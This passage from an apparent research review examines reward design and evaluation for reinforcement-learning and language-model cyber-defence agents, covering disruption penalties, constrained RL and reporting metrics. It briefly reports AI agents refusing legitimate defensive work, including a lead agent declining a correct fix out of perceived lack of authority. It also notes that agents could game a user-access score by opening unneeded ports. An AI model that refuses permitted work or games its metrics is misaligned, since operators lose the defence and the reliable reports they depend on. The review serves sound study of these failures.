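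Differences between models look more like differences in the threshold for acting. Sonnet 4.6 contained something in all 40 OpenSec episodes, compared with 25 for Sonnet 4.5, yet its ratio of wrong to correct containments was slightly lower, at 0.39 instead of 0.44. It seems much more willing to act than Sonnet 4.5, but about as accurate. It also fetched trusted evidence before 72.2% of its containments, the highest share of any model, but this did not stop it from containing a wrong target in 92.5% of episodes.

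The right threshold depends on what the model controls. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one security practitioner wanted models to lean towards false positives, because a person can review and discard a false alarm. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, similarly require stronger evidence before their agents dismiss an alert. Both approaches make sense for sorting alerts, but a model that isolates machines also needs strong evidence before it acts, because its false positives interrupt people's work before anyone has reviewed them.

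Some failures have causes other than poor judgement of evidence. An agent may recognise that a password has been stolen but forget to replace it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that contained the wrong network gateway. A second agent named the right one and cited the supporting record, but the lead refused to change the target because it believed it lacked the authority.

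### Asking a model to avoid disruption

None of the studies discussed here tested prompt wording directly by giving one model the same incidents with and without a request to minimise disruption, then counting wrongful containments and missed attacks. The closest evidence is mixed.

In Balassone and colleagues' contests, the defender's prompt included instructions to keep services running, back up files before changing them and avoid breaking anything, along with a warning that the platform was checking availability. These instructions may have prevented worse damage, but more than half of the teams that patched a vulnerability still lost availability points.

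In CAGE 4, describing the disruption that Restore causes may have deterred the model too much, since it avoided Restore even when the action might have been needed. The difference may arise because a model can easily obey a warning about a named action by never using it, whereas a general request to keep services running requires it to predict which changes will break them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) used a more specific instruction, telling the defender to verify that a service was not required before stopping it, but did not compare results with and without the instruction.

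Other changes in wording also have mixed effects. When the CAGE 4 prompt did not define Remove, the model assumed that it disconnected the host. The researchers also compared three styles of prompt, with one language-model agent in a team of rule-based defenders:

| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and an expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
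| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

The expert role and examples helped two models and hurt GPT-4o-mini. The main experiments used that prompt style even with GPT-4o-mini, so that model's poor results may be partly due to the prompt. With so few episodes, though, the differences could also be due to chance.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that telling a model it has permission to defend a system may also make it refuse more often, perhaps because such statements resemble attempts to get around its safeguards.

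Longer written procedures have had the largest measured benefit. Wang and colleagues gave agents general routines from a working incident-response team that contained no details of the test servers. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 and 12 percentage points on two other servers, probably because it stopped searching once it had covered the categories in the procedure. The routines were meant to make investigations more thorough, and the study did not measure whether they also made the agents more disruptive.

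## What the failures show about reward design, and which remedies have been tested

Six faults in the reward can account for most of the failures described so far. The fact that a fault rewards a behaviour does not prove that any agent has learned it, so the table also summarises what evidence there is that agents have.

| Fault in the reward | Behaviour it can produce | Evidence so far | Check that would reveal it |
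|---|---|---|---|
| Price below the true cost | Restoring a machine at almost every step | Observed in Yawning Titan, where most of the tested rewards had no penalty for Restore | Count how long each machine would be offline if rebuilding took a realistic time |
| Charge for the action in place of the harm | Rebuilding busy servers freely and ignoring intruders on ordinary machines | Default MiniCAGE agents made 81% of their Restores on servers; the inaction is only a calculation | Break Restores down by machine and by whether anyone was using it |
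| One-off charge for lasting harm | Isolating machines early and leaving them isolated | Calculated for Yawning Titan, not observed | Retrain with longer episodes and see whether the agent isolates on weaker evidence |
| Capped penalty | Containing everything once the penalty reaches its cap | Possible under OpenSec's scoring; one small trained model fits the pattern | Compare the share of wrong containments before and after the cap |
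| Missing term | Blocking users along with the attacker | PPO agents in CAGE 4 blocked more under a reward with no term for user access, though other things also differed | Run the policy with no attacker and count the work users lose |
| Charge for commands that never ran | No change in defence, but a misleading score | Observed in CAGE 4 | Compare the commands sent with the actions carried out |

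Most of these checks cannot separate a bad reward from bad training.

### One price for unequal harms

A flat penalty per action is hard to correct because no single value suits every case. Restoring an idle laptop harms nobody, while restoring a busy server may stop many people from working. In CAGE 4, the penalty for work lost to one Restore in an operational zone during that zone's mission is 0 points if the host's user is idle and 50 if the user tries to work on all five steps.

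If one Restore in ten hits a busy host and does 50 points of harm, and the others hit idle hosts and do none, the average harm is 5 points. A designer might reasonably set the penalty at 5. This is too high for an idle host, so the agent may leave an intruder there to avoid the penalty. It is only a tenth of the harm on a busy host, so the agent will restore busy hosts too readily.

Designers could instead adjust the penalty until the agent behaves sensibly, but a penalty tuned against one attacker may make the agent restore too much or too little against another. Kreidl found that the balance between security failures, defensive overhead and lost availability depends on how often attacks come and how fast they progress.

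In their 2026 guidance on how to build environments, Hicks and colleagues warn that designers can accidentally write a reward that treats restoring a user host as equivalent to restoring an operational server. They ask designers to justify and document the values they choose. That won't make the values correct, but it would let an operator see which guesses are built into the agent.

### What potential-based shaping can justify

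Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and one kind of addition provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is a function that gives each state a number. In network defence, Φ could be minus the number of compromised hosts. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

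Σ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. The other term disappears if the designer sets the final potential to zero. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. With the example potential, an agent earns a point for cleaning a host but loses it, apart from discounting, when the attacker returns, so it cannot gain reward by repeatedly letting the attacker in and cleaning up.

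A disruption penalty cannot take this form. If a clean host has no decoys and is not under attack, restoring it and doing nothing can lead to the same next state, so every potential function gives both choices the same F. The disruption penalty has to give them different rewards to stop the agent from restoring clean hosts. Because it is meant to change the best policy, the theorem cannot justify setting the penalty to 0.5, 1 or any other number.

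Φ also poses a practical difficulty because it depends on the state of the network, which the defender only partly sees. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential under those conditions.

### Sparse rewards for a clean network

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default, based on their 2026 experiments. Hicks and colleagues give the same advice, but Bates and Hicks co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent support.

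Sparse rewards work partly because episodes begin with a clean or nearly clean network. An untrained agent earns points from the start and can learn which actions keep earning them. If five hosts were already compromised and only Restore could clean them, an agent choosing at random among CAGE 2's 145 actions would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of cleaning all five in five steps. It would therefore rarely receive the reward it needs to learn from. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the starting state and do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

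They also advise against rewards that consist only of a penalty for disaster. As the defender improves, disasters become rarer and the agent has less to learn from.

The larger problem is that these sparse rewards do not penalise disruption. On a quiet network, an agent that rebuilds a clean machine earns the same point as one that does nothing. The sparse positive agents in MiniCAGE still restored machines in two-thirds of steps.

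A sparse reward could take users into account by giving the point for a step only when no machine is compromised and no user has lost work. None of the studies discussed here tested this. It would also implicitly weigh one interrupted user as heavily as an intruder on every server, because the agent would lose the same point in either case.

### Charging for the work users lose

The CAGE 4 reward penalises lost work, and PPO agents that Dudman and Bull trained on it learned to block and restore less. Han and colleagues penalised agents for every disconnected node, and those agents also isolated only a few nodes. These results make it plausible that penalising lost work helps, but neither study measured the benefit by comparing otherwise identical agents trained with a flat penalty and with a lost-work penalty.

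The main drawback is that the simulator needs realistic users. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing them on real logs or on statistical models of network activity, because a defender trained with simplistic users may learn the wrong times to interrupt people.

The CAGE 4 reward is also harder to learn from because it combines work lost to the attacker with work lost to the defenders' own blocks and Restores, and because all five defenders receive the same total. An agent at headquarters can therefore lose points for a Restore that another agent carried out in a deployed network.

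Part of the total loss is beyond any defender's control. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the H-MARL defenders, puts the attacker's average gain in the undefended contractor network at about 60 points. H-MARL Expert loses about 130 points in total, including about 37 charged directly for Restores. Subtracting both amounts leaves roughly 33 points, so only about a quarter of its loss reflects harm to users and services that the team could have protected.

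### A hard limit on disruption

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit. The designer decides how much disruption is acceptable, D, and the agent looks for the best defence within it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ dₜ] ≤ D

Here rₜ is a reward for security alone, and dₜ is the disruption at step t, such as the number of machines that the defender has taken offline. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

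L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ (E[Σ γᵗ dₜ] − D), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy π to increase L. It also raises the multiplier λ when disruption exceeds the limit D and lowers it, though never below zero, when disruption is under D. For any fixed λ, the agent trains on r − λd, so λ is a disruption penalty whose size the algorithm finds. This helps because an operator can probably set a monthly limit on a server's downtime more easily than judge how many hacked laptops would be as bad as that downtime.

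*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that an agent trained with the Lagrangian method may break the limit during training if the multiplier λ is too small and may learn slowly if λ starts too large. The method gives no strict guarantee that the agent will respect the limit before training converges, and training may not converge. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Lagrangian version of PPO did not converge in any of six simple test environments, none of which involved network defence. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep each update within the limit, converged in only two.

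A limit on the average also permits rare, severe outages. Suppose an operator allows an average of 10 machine-steps offline per episode, ignoring discounting. A defender meets that limit if it causes no downtime in 99 episodes and takes ten machines offline for all 100 steps of the hundredth. Operators who could not accept that last episode would need a separate limit on the worst case.

The best worked example in security comes from Hammar and Stadler, whose system decides when to add servers to a web service. It uses as few servers as possible while keeping average availability above a chosen minimum. They solve the problem with linear programming instead of reinforcement learning, in under two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 servers. When neither of two threshold rules meets the minimum exactly, the best strategy can require choosing between them at random.

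That floor governs how many servers to add, not how often to rebuild them. The controllers that rebuild servers still balance recovery speed against recovery frequency, using a weight the designer chooses. A separate rule limits how many servers can be rebuilt at once, and the surrounding software enforces it regardless of the controllers' output. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also uses a Lagrangian for constrained intrusion response, and proves that for any fixed λ, some optimal strategy has a threshold form.

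None of the studies discussed here trained a cyber-gym defender with a Lagrangian limit on the disruption it causes. Kunz and colleagues came closest with a 60% availability limit, but they enforced it with a fixed penalty instead of searching for a multiplier.

### Training for several objectives at once

Multi-objective training keeps security and availability as separate rewards, so the operator can see how much of either each trade-off would sacrifice before choosing one. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), using an enlarged CAGE 2 network with the meander attacker. The first objective was the ordinary CAGE 2 reward. The second, "sign of life", counted the ports that a simulated user could reach on randomly selected machines. A Restore closes the ports of any extra services that the defender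 has started on a machine, so restoring lowers this score.

The team trained 11 versions of PPO, moving the weight from defence to user access in steps of 0.1. The table shows five of them, with average totals over 512 steps.

| Weight on user access | Defence reward | User access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

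Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 doubled user access, adding about five units for each point of defence lost. Between 0.6 and 0.8, access rose by less than half a unit per point lost, and above 0.8 by only about a tenth of a unit. An operator would therefore need a strong reason to go past 0.6. A single score would not have shown where the gains fell off.

However, the measure of user access counts open ports rather than finished work, so an agent could raise its score by starting services that open more ports but that nobody needs. The extra access in the table may therefore overstate the benefit to users.

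Each policy took about 4 hours to train, or 44 hours for all 11. Adding a third objective at the same spacing would require 66 policies and about 264 hours of training. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. It took 48 hours to train, but requests for different trade-offs typically produced the same results. They suggest that the method performed poorly because the game was too noisy for it to separate the effects of good decisions from luck.

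Separating the rewards can also help learning. In a simpler experiment, the team split the CAGE 2 reward into two parts and weighted them equally. This did not change which policy was best, but the agent learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO and finished with a reward about 17% higher.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, change the priorities after training instead. At each step, they mix the trained policy with a second one that favours protecting selected servers:

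π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_priority

The operator can change α during an incident without retraining. With a bonus added during training, about 91% of the agent's actions served the chosen priority on a network of 16 hosts, but that share fell sharply on larger networks. With α set to 1, the share stayed close to 100% on networks of up to 61 hosts, but the agent received considerably less ordinary reward.

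These results do not show that the defender caused less disruption. One priority is called availability, but its score counts attacks that the defender prevented or repaired, not downtime that it caused. Restoring a compromised server raises the score even if people were using the server, so an agent with nearly perfect "availability" might still keep taking the server offline.

### Restricting the available actions

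Designers can also prevent some disruptive actions regardless of the reward. H-MARL Expert investigates by default and may use Remove or Restore only after finding signs of compromise, such as malicious files. Trained policies then choose the machine and the exact action. Singh and colleagues compared it with three alternatives that received the same kinds of observation. H-MARL Meta uses the same trained policies but learns when to investigate and when to recover. H-MARL Collective learns these decisions and the details together. The third alternative is a single policy that is not divided in this way.

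| Defender | Reward | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries | Share useful | Clean hosts | Mean steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | 6.07 | 2.20 | 73% | 81% | 44.8 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | 5.79 | 3.74 | 61% | 77% | 62.6 |
| H-MARL Collective | −255.6 | 3.41 | 5.79 | 37% | 85% | 35.5 |
| Single policy | −180.0 | 10.45 | 27.99 | 27% | 77% | 56.1 |

The fixed rule wasted far fewer recoveries on clean machines than the single policy did, and it also achieved the best reward. Among the remedies, this is the best evidence that a change in design reduces needless disruption, although the defenders also differed in how they were trained.

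Fixed rules become harder to write as agents get more actions to choose from. When Singh and colleagues added traffic blocking, they had no clear rule for when to use it, so they made the Expert version choose it 25% of the time when a host showed no signs of compromise. Training became unstable, and the Meta version, which learned when to block, did better.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes a more formal restriction, in which a solver checks the agent's decisions against written safety and security requirements and gives feedback that steers it towards acceptable actions. This can enforce a requirement such as keeping a particular server online, but only if someone has written it down correctly.

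Hicks and colleagues recommend the more modest step of masking invalid actions, so that the agent cannot choose an action that is impossible in its current state. In CAGE 4, invalid actions include new commands that an agent issues while it is still busy.

Restricting an agent's actions does not fix its reward. If the Yawning Titan agents could restore only compromised nodes, they would still restore one on about 90% of steps, because the attacker compromises a node that often. Strict rules can also block necessary actions. A ban on isolating a server prevents needless isolation, but it also stops the defender from disconnecting the server during a ransomware outbreak.

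### Language-model guidance during training

A language model can advise an agent during training without being part of the finished defender. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the first two CAGE Challenges. After every ten batches of play, the method describes to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 20 recent moments when an attacker had just spread to a new host. In CAGE 2, the model recommends Analyse, Remove or Restore for particular hosts. The PPO agent still chooses every action, but it earns a bonus of up to 0.01 when its choice matches the advice.

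The table shows mean rewards in CAGE 2. The potential-based agents used a potential calculated from the defender's observations, and each figure is the best of three settings.

| | Ordinary PPO | Potential-based shaping | Language-model guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line, 100,000 steps | −89.7 | −88.1 | −61.3 |
| B-line, 300,000 steps | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| Meander, 100,000 steps | −139.9 | −132.7 | −98.8 |
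| Meander, 300,000 steps | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Guidance mainly sped up learning, and most of its advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Potential-based shaping ended up performing worse than ordinary PPO against both attackers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, not that an agent will find it sooner.

Martinez and colleagues report only rewards, so it is unclear whether the guided agents restored fewer clean machines. The bonuses favour Restore. Before any advice arrives, Restore earns twice the bonus of Remove, and if the model does not mention a host that the attacker has just reached, restoring that host earns the full bonus. This bias may be harmless, because a bonus of 0.01 is only a hundredth of the Restore penalty if both are on the same scale. But the remedy speeds up learning under the existing penalty without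 correcting it.

Language models can also write the reward, as in the Cyberwheel experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues. The defenders in those experiments could not restore or isolate machines, so the results do not show whether a language model would set a sensible penalty for these actions.

### What to report beside the score

Researchers cannot tell from an agent's average reward whether the reward function was well designed. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They recommend also recording which hosts the attacker reaches, where the defender acts and how often it uses each action.

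The first measure papers should add is the number of Restores on clean hosts, alongside total Restores. H-MARL Meta and the single policy have almost the same reward, but the single policy wasted more than seven times as many recoveries. Papers should also define a "clean" host and state whether the counts are for one agent or the whole team. Singh and colleagues list about 8 recoveries per episode for H-MARL Expert, while Rice and colleagues counted about 37 Restores for the same defender. These counts would roughly agree if the smaller one were an average over the team's five agents.

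Evaluations should report lost user work separately, split into losses caused by the attacker and losses caused by the defender. Running the same policy with no attacker gives a simple estimate of the defender's share, since every disruptive action would then be a response to a false alarm. In gyms without users, the number of steps each machine spends offline is a reasonable substitute, provided that a rebuild takes a realistic amount of time.

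The time to first containment shows whether a defender avoids disruption by acting too late. A defender that never contains an attack has no such time, so the average needs to be reported with the share of attacks it never contained. Speed alone is not enough, since H-MARL Collective recovered machines fastest and kept the most hosts clean but had the worst reward and the most disruptions of the critical service.

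Bates and colleagues measure worst-case results by averaging the worst 5% of outcomes. That average covers 50 episodes in an evaluation of 1,000, but only five in an evaluation of 100, which is too few for a stable estimate. The same calculation would be useful for lost user work, because an operator may accept a little downtime every day but not a complete shutdown once a year. Bates and colleagues also recommend randomising who moves first and reporting how much results vary between training runs.

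All of these numbers should be compared with baselines. A defender that does nothing shows how much damage the attacker would cause alone, and one that restores everything in rotation shows whether the trained agent gains anything from reading the alerts. According to *Beyond CAGE*, the CAGE 2 organisers supplied a defender that sleeps, one that acts at random and a rule-based one that uses only Restore. In one such comparison, by Mujtaba and colleagues, a PPO agent had the best reward but protected three important servers about as badly as a defender that only monitored the network, because its reward left those servers out.

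Hammar and Stadler's reporting is a good model. The table shows their results for a service that started with three servers. Each step lasted a minute.

| Strategy | Service availability | Steps before recovery starts | Recovery frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-based recovery | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Rebuild every 15 steps | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| No recovery | 8% | never recovers | 0% |

The alert-based system responds much faster than the fixed schedule, but it rebuilds more often and improves availability by only two percentage points. Reporting these results separately lets readers judge whether the improvement is worth the extra rebuilding, which they couldn't do from a single combined score. The availability figure counts only steps on which too many servers were compromised or crashed, so a full account would also include the time lost to rebuilding.

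Rice and colleagues found that the official CAGE 4 evaluation script does not save the reward for each step, the mission phase or the true state of the network. The simulator's function for dividing the reward among hosts fails with an error. Evaluators therefore have to add their own logging to count Restores on clean machines. Rice and colleagues also examined five published tables that compare defenders, and none gave all the details needed for a fair comparison: the exact version of each defender, how it sampled its actions, what counted as a correct recovery and which attacker it faced.
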